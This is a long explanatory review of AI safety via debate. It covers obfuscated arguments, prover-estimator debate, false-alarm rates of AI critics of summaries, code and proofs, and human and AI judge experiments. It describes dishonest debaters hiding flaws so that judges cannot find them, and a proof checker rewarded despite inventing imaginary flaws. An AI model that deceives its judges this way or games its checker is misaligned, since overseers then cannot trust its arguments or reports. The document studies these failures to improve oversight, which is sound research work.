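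The judge's instructions show how much these rules rely on good arguments being impossible to defeat. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and make true claims. If the debaters stop before the depth limit, the judge should also assume that no remaining claim has an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted. But if sound claims generally have convincing false defeaters, a dishonest debater will keep raising them, and the debate will rarely stop early in favour of the truth.

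### Surviving one reply or the whole debate

Demski distinguished two kinds of honesty, a-honesty and b-honesty. A statement is a-honest if no honest reply would immediately make the judge disbelieve it. It is b-honest if the judge would still believe it at the end of an honest debate.

A false claim about the length of a route through 50 cities is not a-honest, because an opponent can point to the leg with the wrong distance. But a false claim that there are 82,026 primes below 2<sup>20</sup> may still be a-honest, because exposing the error takes 20 splits. A judge who trusts the debaters only to be a-honest can therefore believe a claim about the route's length, but not one about the number of primes.

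Demski thought training could establish a-honesty gradually. If honest refutations are fairly easy to find, debaters learn to make honest opening statements, then honest first replies, and so on. He saw no similar way to build up b-honesty, because honesty at each level depends on the rest of the debate already being honest. Without that honesty, he expected debaters to learn to push their contradictions further and further down the tree.

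Demski therefore suggested training debaters to be a-honest, freezing them, and letting the judge consult them while training the next generation. The judge could then check more claims directly, so one reply would be enough to expose a wider range of errors. Repeating the process might eventually allow debate to handle the very large calculations in the PSPACE result. But Demski didn't claim to know how to make the first debaters a-honest, and any mistakes in the frozen debaters would carry over into the next round of training.

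His test also still needs undefeated arguments. The definition of a-honesty doesn't count dishonest replies, but a judge who hears a convincing one has to take it into account.

### Flaws that exist but nobody can find

The PSPACE theorem and Shah's proof both assume that the debaters can find any flaw that exists. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this assumption had failed in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong overall, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

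A counting example that Barnes and colleagues described earlier, adapted here to primes, shows how this works. Suppose both debaters know how many primes there are below 2<sup>20</sup>. They can count the primes exactly in any block of 1,024 numbers, but can only estimate the count for larger ranges. Alice overstates the total by eight and spreads the excess evenly each time she splits a range. Bob knows her total is wrong, but his estimates aren't accurate enough to show which half contains more of the excess, so he has to guess. If the excess ends up in eight of the 1,024 blocks, Bob has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching one of them. Otherwise the judge checks a correct claim, and Alice wins with a false total.

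Barnes and Christiano give a more general method. To defend a false answer, the debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim and argues that it supports the answer, then defends both statements in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, two rounds produce four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and still only one is false.

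The honest debater can now say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long, sound argument. Suppose the judge checks 50 random steps of a 1,000-step argument. If one step is false, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, finding all 50 steps correct raises the probability that it is sound only to about 51%. Checking nearly all the steps would give the judge more confidence, but a judge who could do that would have little need for a debate.

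Obfuscated arguments undermine the assumption that bad arguments have defeaters, even if every flaw can be described. The objection "Step 617 is wrong" would defeat such an argument at once, but neither debater knows which step is wrong. If the judge accepts "there is a mistake somewhere" as an objection, many good arguments are defeated too. It is therefore hard for the judge to both catch obfuscated arguments and avoid false defeaters.

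Some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has smaller factors. A standard test shows that it does. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there are no factors below it and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without doing something close to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause much trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than following the proof behind the test. They found it harder to identify anything distinctive about the bad arguments in their physics debates.

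One commenter proposed starting a second debate about whether an argument was suspicious in this way. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that an expert could always justify the suspicion. The expert's reason might be a feeling, developed by working on many physics problems, that one approach is messy and another is clean. A judge without that experience has no good way to check that feeling.

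Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA. These are roughly the questions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out and a judge to check using random sampling. This removes much of debate's original appeal, which was that the judge could trust an enormous argument after the debaters explored one small part of it.

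### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* summarises. In this protocol, the debaters must write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of repeatedly splitting claims. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power.

For a large change to a piece of software, the debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This makes it much harder to hide a mistake behind claims that neither side can check. However, debate can no longer supervise conclusions whose full justification is too long to write down. The protocol no longer requires all-powerful debaters, but it still needs a judge who is reliably right about the individual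 steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the splitting but gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, tries to establish a claim, while Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely her supporting claims are to be true.

1. Alice breaks the main claim down into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
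4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches a question that human judgement can settle.

In the older recursive debates, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument, whereas here Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs all of 1,000 smaller claims to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.999. Neither debater can make a better estimate, so Alice can't choose a claim where she expects Bob to be badly wrong, and Bob can beat her without finding the false claim.

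The paper's proof constructs a suitable Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This produces probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, and Bob needs not much more computation than Alice. The construction is possible because the analysis fixes Alice's strategy first and lets Bob respond to it. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when she uses obfuscated arguments.

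However, suppose Alice is honest and all 1,000 claims are true, but Bob still gives each a probability of 0.999. Each estimate is off by only 0.001, which is negligible for any single claim but decisive for the conclusion, because Bob would give the same estimates if exactly one claim were false and he didn't know which. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both arguments.

Alice therefore needs a **stable** argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. Suppose the conclusion holds if at least 900 of the 1,000 claims are true. If Bob gives every claim a probability of 0.999, he expects only one to be false, and the chance that more than 100 are false is below 1%. To deny the conclusion, he would have to lower the average to about 0.9. If the claims are all true and Alice can defend them, she can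 choose one that Bob has noticeably underestimated. In a software review, she might supply many overlapping tests so that a small doubt about each one doesn't undermine the case for her code.

An honest Alice can always win if she has at least one stable argument made of solvable parts, even if all the others she could give are unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem incorrect. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the probability of each smaller claim on its own.

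Stability is a reasonable requirement when the evidence consists of rough human judgements. But it excludes many ordinary proofs, where a single wrong step can ruin the conclusion, unless Alice can establish the conclusion in a more robust way. The protocol is deliberately cautious, so it may reject good arguments, but this doesn't help a dishonest Alice get a bad one accepted.

The protocol treats human judgement as an "oracle", a source that gives a fixed answer to each question. The main results cover yes-or-no questions where the correct answer has a proof that passes a check using these human answers and the wrong answer does not. The formal model therefore assumes that good arguments can survive and bad ones can't. If people consistently give a wrong answer to a basic question, the protocol treats that answer as correct. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice then protects the judge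 from being misled about what the human answers imply, but not from mistakes in the answers themselves.

| Protocol | What an honest debater must be able to do | What the judge must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate in the 2018 theorem | Find the best reply, however much computation it takes | The last, smallest claim |
| Rounds with cross-examination | Find the flaw in the opponent's argument, however large | The last round, including whether undisputed claims are safe to trust |
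| Doubly-efficient debate | Write out the whole argument | Any written step that the debate turns on |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give a stable argument, or estimate about as well as the prover | The basic questions at the end of each branch |

The two newer protocols make much more realistic demands on the debaters, but all four need a judge who gets the basic questions right.

### Where the last check is reliable

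The assumption is very plausible in arithmetic and formal proof. A computer can check each step by fixed rules, so eloquence can't change the result. Barnes and colleagues were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so they chose physics puzzles that needed little mathematical working for their experiments. Some practical disputes also end in an easy check. In the software example, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to which version of a library the company has installed, and the judge can then look it up.

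Kovařík and Carey similarly point out that it is easy to tell who has won an argument about the solution to a set of equations, or a game of Go. But they say a compelling lie may beat the correct answer when the question is where to have dinner or which of two immigration policies would do more good.

Breaking a hard question into smaller ones doesn't always make the last question easy, because the differences the judge needs to detect can shrink too. Barnes and Christiano gave two honest arguments from their physics debates, each of which had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree filled in. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

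Some true answers don't have a suitable tree. Barnes and colleagues considered a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies. Videos clearly showed what happened, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation, so the question was unsuitable for testing debate. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step.

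Value judgements raise a different problem, because people may disagree about what the last check should be. A commenter on the 2019 work gave the example of whether viruses are alive. Once people understand the biology, they can stop insisting on a yes or no, but someone asking whether action A or action B is right still has to choose, even if "right" is too vague to settle the matter. Another commenter, responding to Barnes and Christiano, argued that beliefs come in mutually supporting sets. A Christian and an atheist arguing about the origin of life may never reach a step both accept, because each has assumptions that justify rejecting the other's objection. They could keep splitting their dispute into smaller claims for a long time without reaching one that a neutral judge can check.

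Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but usually only after the judge has to decide the debate. Barnes and Christiano consider an event with a 98% chance of happening. If the judge rewards whichever debater's estimate was closer to the outcome, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will win 98 times out of 100 against an honest one who says 98%. They fix this with a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence so heavily that the honest estimate does better on average. But the rule needs an outcome to score the estimates against. For a forecast about 2040, the judge's opinion has to stand in for the outcome, so a debater gains by shifting that opinion, whether or not the shift makes it more accurate.

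## How often critics defeat correct work

To get around Shah's objection, Demski assumed only that false defeaters are harder to find than true ones, even if every argument has a defeater. In a note he later added to *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he called this a weaker assumption than Shah's and said he would rather rely on it.

### How much harder lying has to be

Demski hoped that, because training proceeds in small steps, honest debaters would never get past clumsy lies to skilful ones, though he admitted that it was hard to be confident of this. It would have to be true at every stage of training, and a single kind of lie that is easy to learn could make it false. Language models also start with some skill at lying, because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of skilful deception.

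Demski's scoring rule has a penalty of 2 points and a gain of 1, so a debater who objects to a lie gains points on average only if true refutations succeed more than twice as often as the false replies to them.

However, some lies are easier to defend than others, and a debater can choose the easiest. Demski concluded that a general guarantee would require the easiest lie to be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. This condition seems unlikely to hold on every topic.

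He did expect honesty to reinforce itself once judges can tell truth from lies fairly reliably. As debaters lie less, their opponents risk less by objecting, which makes lying even less attractive. But dishonesty can also reinforce itself. If true refutations are hard to find, opponents stop looking for them, and lying carries no risk.

### What happens when critics try harder

A simple model with invented numbers shows how more searching can cancel out a difference in difficulty. Suppose half of all arguments are good. One attempt by a critic defeats a bad argument with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.3. The attempts are independent, nobody can answer them, and the judge accepts only the arguments that survive every attempt. After *n* attempts, the judge's accuracy is

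½(1 − 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>) + ½(0.7<sup>*n*</sup>).

| Attempts | Bad arguments that survive | Good arguments that survive | Judge's accuracy | Chance that a survivor is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| 2 | 4% | 49% | 72.5% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 17% | 58% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 3% | 51% | over 99.99% |

The critic's second attempt defeats another 16 of every 100 bad arguments but also another 21 of every 100 good ones, so accuracy falls. After ten attempts, the judge rejects almost everything and is barely more accurate than a coin flip.

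The few arguments that survive are still nearly all good. More searching makes this judge too strict, but survival is no less informative. A judge who would much rather reject a good argument than accept a bad one might tolerate the strictness at first, but after ten attempts only 28 of every 1,000 good arguments survive.

The judge could do much better by counting how many of the ten attempts to defeat an argument succeed. Rejecting an argument only when at least six succeed gives 96% accuracy. But a debater who wants to win will present only the objections that work, so counting is more useful to a researcher who runs a critic ten times than to a judge who listens to a debate.

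Accuracy also holds up if some good arguments are impossible to defeat. Suppose half of the good arguments are, and each attempt to defeat one of the others succeeds with probability 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.3. The judge is then right about 75% of the time, whether critics make one attempt or ten.

Rebuttals also help if they work better against false defeaters than true ones. Suppose honest debaters rebut 90% of false defeaters, while dishonest debaters persuade the judge to reject 25% of true ones. Accuracy reaches 92% after five attempts, then drops to 87% after ten and 61% after fifty. Unless honest rebuttals always work, a critic who keeps searching will eventually defeat good arguments.

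Training could also make each attempt more effective, which is more worrying. If one attempt defeated 95% of bad arguments and 90% of good ones, the judge's accuracy would be 52.5%. Only two-thirds of the surviving arguments would be good, so survival would be weak evidence.

### Critics of summaries and code

We can compare real critics with these invented ones using two rates. The detection rate is the share of flawed work that a critic rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Early studies measured the detection rate better than the false-alarm rate.

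Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to imitate human criticisms of short summaries. The model had to produce a criticism even when a summary was perfect, and a separate score estimated whether the criticism was helpful. People then looked for flaws in summaries, sometimes with the help of up to eight of the model's criticisms. They found fault with 78% of the summaries the model had written when they had this help, compared with 54% when they didn't.

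The help might have led readers to notice more real flaws or to accept imaginary ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't yet tell a valid criticism of a poor answer from a misleading criticism of a good one. This is a small-scale version of Shah's objection. They got around it by asking people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw in each, which readers weren't told. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

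The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the readers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without it, so the help raised detection without making readers noticeably less reliable. More than a quarter of the criticisms were invalid even when people worked alone. Every summary in this part of the study had a planted flaw, so these figures don't show how often readers would raise false alarms about sound summaries.

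Saunders and colleagues also compared how well their models could recognise a poor answer with how well they could explain what was wrong with it. They found no clear sign that the gap between these two abilities was smaller in larger models. This matters for debate because a flaw can defeat an argument only if a debater points it out.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to review computer code. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and then rated several reviews of it. CriticGPT learned to write reviews like those they rated highly. It caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced human reviewers did, but it also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints.

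In one example, CriticGPT correctly flagged that users could bypass a check meant to keep them inside a safe folder. It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, because users might want to write to them, but the task didn't require write access.

Critics that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones, partly because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that could favour longer or shorter reviews, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but more than people working without it.

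They measured these results on code with a known bug, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for correct code. In another of their experiments, which is closer to a judge's problem, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed a set of tests and one that failed, along with an AI critic's review of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked and couldn't run the code.

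The reviews made no significant difference to their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was too weak to find the bugs, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the working solutions. They used an early version of the critic, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows that a critic can be good at finding planted bugs without helping a judge choose between two answers when both are criticized.

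### Checking proofs

Mathematics allows a cleaner measurement, because experts can usually settle whether a proof works. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 AI-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from easily repaired slips. Eleven models then each judged every proof four times, and the table shows results for six of these models. The last column counts a detection only if the model's explanation also agreed well enough with the experts'.

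| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection with an adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55.2% | 8.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

If half the proofs were correct, GPT-5.5 would be right 76% of the time, almost the same as the invented critic after one attempt. Most models either catch many flaws and raise many false alarms, or catch few flaws and raise few false alarms. But GPT-5.5 caught more flaws than GPT-5.2 and raised fewer false alarms, so a better model can improve detection without raising more false alarms.

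At these rates, repeated checking can also raise accuracy with one critic and lower it with another. If checks were independent and the judge accepted only proofs that survived five of them, accuracy with Claude Opus 4.8 would rise from 67% to 87%. With GPT-5.5 it would fall from 76% to 65%, because its higher false-alarm rate would lead the judge to reject most of the correct proofs.

When GPT-5.5 rightly rejected a flawed proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. This may not matter if only the verdict is needed, but in a debate an opponent could refute the faulty explanation and leave the judge believing the proof is correct.

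Kong and colleagues selected proofs that a smaller AI checker couldn't judge consistently. Ordinary proofs would probably be easier to judge. Most of the hard cases they used to train their own checker were flawed, so they added about 1,200 repaired proofs to correct a bias towards rejection. A critic's false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on its training data, as well as on how hard good proofs are to attack.

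In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the survival model's rule to real proofs, rejecting a proof as soon as any check reported a flaw. Their most effective version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks in total. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems that people had already graded.

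A single check detected about 66% of the flawed solutions (calculated from the reported combined score) and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the correct ones. Repeated checking detected 81.6% of the flawed solutions but wrongly flagged 15% of the correct ones. If half the solutions were flawed, repeated checking would raise accuracy from about 79% to 83%.

Seven independent checks with the original false-alarm rate would have rejected 45% of the correct solutions. They would also have missed only about one flawed solution in 2,000, whereas the real checks missed 18%. The comparison is rough because checking half a proof isn't the same as checking all of it, but it suggests that repeated checks often go wrong on the same proofs. This critic may almost never reject many of the correct proofs, but the same seems true of many flawed ones.

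Majority voting hardly improved on a single check, although counting worked well in the invented model. Huang and colleagues explain that any one check is unlikely to find a subtle error. If a critic notices a flaw only one time in four, it will usually vote to accept the proof.

They also read some of the supposed false alarms to see whether the objections made sense. Ten of the 20 from GPT-5-mini identified serious errors that the human graders had missed, six concerned minor errors and four were nonsense. Eighteen of the 20 from Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, were nonsense. If the GPT-5-mini sample is typical, only about 3% of the solutions marked correct were rejected on nonsensical grounds, far fewer than the 15% in the raw figures.

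That is good news for debate, but the reviewers were testing their own method, and they had read the model's objection before deciding whether it was right. If a false objection had convinced them, they would have counted it as a real error that the graders had missed. This is less of a concern for Olympiad problems, which an expert can work through independently, than for a summary or a forecast.

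In research mathematics it can be unclear what counts as a false alarm. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checker that examines each step of a proof and tries to confirm any flaw it finds before rejecting the proof. It rejected all ten flawed proofs but also three of the eleven valid ones, a false-alarm rate of 27%. The sample is small, and a checker that catches only 75% of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

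One of the three rejected proofs divided by numbers that its stated assumptions allowed to be zero. A human expert had accepted it because people in the field assume these numbers are positive. The checker's objection was literally correct, but the proof was sound by the standards of its intended readers. A judge from outside the field would have trouble deciding whether the objection should count against the proof.

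*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), one researcher's account of using AI agents in economic theory, describes critics making similar complaints about conventions and demanding needless generality. A person had to separate these from the real problems, and the researcher didn't measure how reliably that worked. The researcher also warns that the AI that proposes a claim and the AI that checks it may share the same mistake, in which case more attacks won't expose it.

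Checking whole papers is harder still. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors in them. Even after eight runs, the checkers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that weren't among the known ones. Some of these may be real errors that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so their number is only an upper limit on false alarms. It also doesn't measure how often the checkers raise false alarms on correct papers, because every paper tested contained an error.

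### A second check on the critic

Training can encourage a critic to invent flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a checker lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's. If the checker and the expert both gave a flawed proof 0, the checker got the full reward, even if every problem it listed was imaginary.

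Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the checker's reports. They multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a worthless explanation received no reward.

After this change, the average rating of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave those ratings itself, so some of the improvement may come from the checker learning to write reports that it rates highly. The ratings also don't show how often the checker raises false alarms on correct proofs. But the design does directly address false defeaters, because the objections are themselves checked.

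Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and debate rests on a similar hope. They relied on this to label new proofs automatically. They counted an objection only if most of the second checks confirmed it, and marked a proof down only if it had several confirmed objections. This method completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. But both models had already learned to recognize real flaws from the experts' original ratings, and debaters who learn only from a judge's reactions would have no comparable training.

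The finished system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its proofs for those five passed all 64 checks. If each check independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. So some good arguments can withstand a capable critic's extensive search for flaws.

These proofs were far from typical, because the system started with 64 attempts at each problem and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds, often to address problems the checker reported, until one passed. An honest debater might prepare an argument in much the same way. But the proofs passed a critic trained to judge them accurately, which is easier than surviving one trained to defeat them.

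### When a false alarm becomes a false defeater

A false alarm defeats a good argument only if the judge believes it. If a critic objects to 20% of good arguments and the judge believes half of those objections, the critic defeats 10% of good arguments. The proof studies count every rejection by the critic, whether or not it would convince anyone else. CriticGPT's users are more like judges. They removed many of its comments but kept some that described invented bugs.

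A judge's scepticism also affects how many flawed arguments the judge rejects. Suppose a critic detects 70% of flawed arguments and raises false alarms on 20% of good ones. A judge who believes 90% of the true objections and half of the false ones will reject 63% of the flawed arguments and 10% of the good ones. A judge who believes half of all objections, true or false, will reject 35% and 10%. Neither the false-alarm rate nor the critic's detection rate distinguishes these judges, because both rates are the same in each case.

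Most of these critics also had little incentive to mislead. Saunders and colleagues trained their critics to imitate honest human criticism. McAleese and colleagues told contractors to favour accurate reviews, and the contractors knew about the planted bugs. The DeepSeek checker was rewarded for agreeing with experts. But a debater arguing against a correct proof has an incentive to find an objection whose flaw the judge can't spot.

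A trained debater could therefore probably defeat correct work more often than these false-alarm rates suggest, at least before anyone answers the objections, but how much more often is unknown. Demski's hope depends on how quickly false objections improve compared with true ones, and a single pair of rates can't show that. A better test would reward a critic for convincing the judge that the work is flawed, even when it is correct, and measure both rates at several points in training. If the judge rejected few correct proofs at first but many later on, the early results would have understated the problem.

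## Experiments with debates before human and AI judges

In a complete debate, somebody can answer a critic's objection before the judge decides. Researchers have been testing since 2018 whether this is enough for the true side to win, with mixed results. Most recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading an AI debate moved people towards the truth but gave AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings. Much of the variation in results seems to depend on what the judge could check and how well the dishonest side could lie.

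### Pixels that nobody can fake

The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues is still unusual for how strong its debaters were. Before each move, a search program tested 10,000 continuations on the actual judge, so the liar could see how the judge would react. The liar could also try all nine false digits on each image, and it won if any of them convinced the judge. The true digit still won on 85.2% of images when the judge saw only four pixels, while the judge alone got 48.2% right from four random pixels.

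The honest player did better when it moved second, especially if the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

| Pixels | Liar names its digit in advance | Honest player wins when moving first | Honest player wins when moving second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The honest debater gained 14 to 17 percentage points by moving second when the liar could change its answer, but only about 3 when the liar had committed to a digit.

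Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Debaters could say anything they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel, which nobody could fake. If Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob can call it a blade of grass, and she can then ask why there is no green above or below it. Each new lie has to fit more of the picture, and lying about any pixel is risky because Alice can reveal that pixel to prove Bob wrong. The researchers played only informally, but they found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

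### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Quotations can serve the same purpose in debates about a text. Several research groups have used QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters read the passage, and the judge has to rely on what they say about it. Parrish and colleagues tried this with human debaters in 2022, first with one turn per debater and then with two. Neither version made the judges significantly more accurate.

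Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let debaters argue at greater length. Most of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The stories were science fiction, averaging about 28,000 characters, and the judges never saw them in full. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could misinterpret a passage but couldn't invent one. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing 0.05 points for each extra round.

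Michael and colleagues compared debate with **consultancy**, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The adviser gets twice as much space per round as a debater, so the judge can see the same amount of text in either format. The researchers intended consultancy as a worst case of training an AI on human approval, where no opponent has a reason to expose the AI's mistakes.

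| Who argued | Format | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| People | Consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Human consultants quoted more of the story than human debaters did, yet their judges were less accurate. Having an opponent therefore seems to have helped judges in a way that quotations alone did not. A claim about the story becomes more credible if an opponent who has read it can't find a passage that contradicts it. In consultancy, the judge had to get such passages from the consultant, and dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

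The human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which is encouraging because debate is meant for questions where the judge can't read all the evidence. The scores are a little less encouraging, since a judge who put both answers at 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges of human debates did better than that, averaging −0.89, but the average for each of the other three formats was worse than −1.

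Michael and colleagues then looked at why judges chose the false answer in some of the human debates. An error could have several causes. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. Stopping early may also help explain why the short debates of 2022 didn't work.

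These errors matter for Shah's objection because a false defeater does less harm if an honest debater could have answered it. In nearly half of the errors, the story contained evidence that the honest debater might have used to do so. The 29% in which the liar appealed to a judge's mistaken intuition are more worrying, because even a better honest debater might not have been able to correct that intuition.

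### Whether better debaters help the truth

Replacing GPT-4 with people raised the judges' accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six in consultancy. Michael and colleagues took this as evidence that greater skill in arguing makes judges more accurate when there is an opponent and less accurate when there isn't.

The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the results for GPT-4 debates didn't differ significantly from those for human debates. GPT-4 was also surprisingly bad at misleading judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suspect that its training to be helpful and honest partly explains this. It was also poor at finding evidence, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

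Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the trend with many more debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), comparing 23 configurations of language models. They again hid the passages from the judges. They made some debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model rated most convincing, a method called best-of-N. Debaters that won more often against other models also led judges to the right answer more often when they debated copies of themselves. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Human judges also did better with debate than with consultancy.

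Picking the best of a few arguments is a mild way to make a debater stronger. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to debate itself, again about hidden passages. They measured its skill by how often it beat versions of itself from other points in training. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers said no other method they tested showed a significant improvement of this kind.

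Arnesen and colleagues also trained their judge to give well-calibrated probabilities, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer. The same talk describes an earlier study in which an AI judge believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. Suppose the judge does this whether or not the adviser is right. Since the adviser is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 50%.

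Almost any debate would look good beside that. Some of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy may therefore come from using gullible judges.

Still, the honest side's advantage grew with debaters' skill in both of these experiments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also found that models argued most persuasively for positions they already believed, and the paper presents this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The questions were subjective, though, so the result shows an advantage for sincerity, which a model that sincerely believes something false would presumably share.

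### Judges with no passage to rely on

Verified quotations may explain much of this success. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested questions with no hidden text, including problems in maths, logic and science, where the debaters' only advantage over the judge was greater ability. Debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered without help. In one comparison, it did slightly better than consultancy but improved on the unaided answers of only one of four AI judges, and more persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate.

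One reason may be that a judge who can already solve many of the problems has less to gain from debate. Another is that AI judges don't always check the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied code and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify.

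Adding a critic can make a judge less careful. Two of the pairings of debater and judge gained nothing from debate, and in both, the judge's rate of verifying answers fell by tens of percentage points after a critic joined. Suppose a critic says that a piece of code fails when it receives an empty list. The judge can find out whether this is true by tracing the code with an empty list, but learns nothing about the code by merely noting that the critic reported a failure.

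Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and that a single independent critique gave most of the benefit. The back-and-forth that Irving and colleagues considered essential may therefore add little on problems the judge can check.

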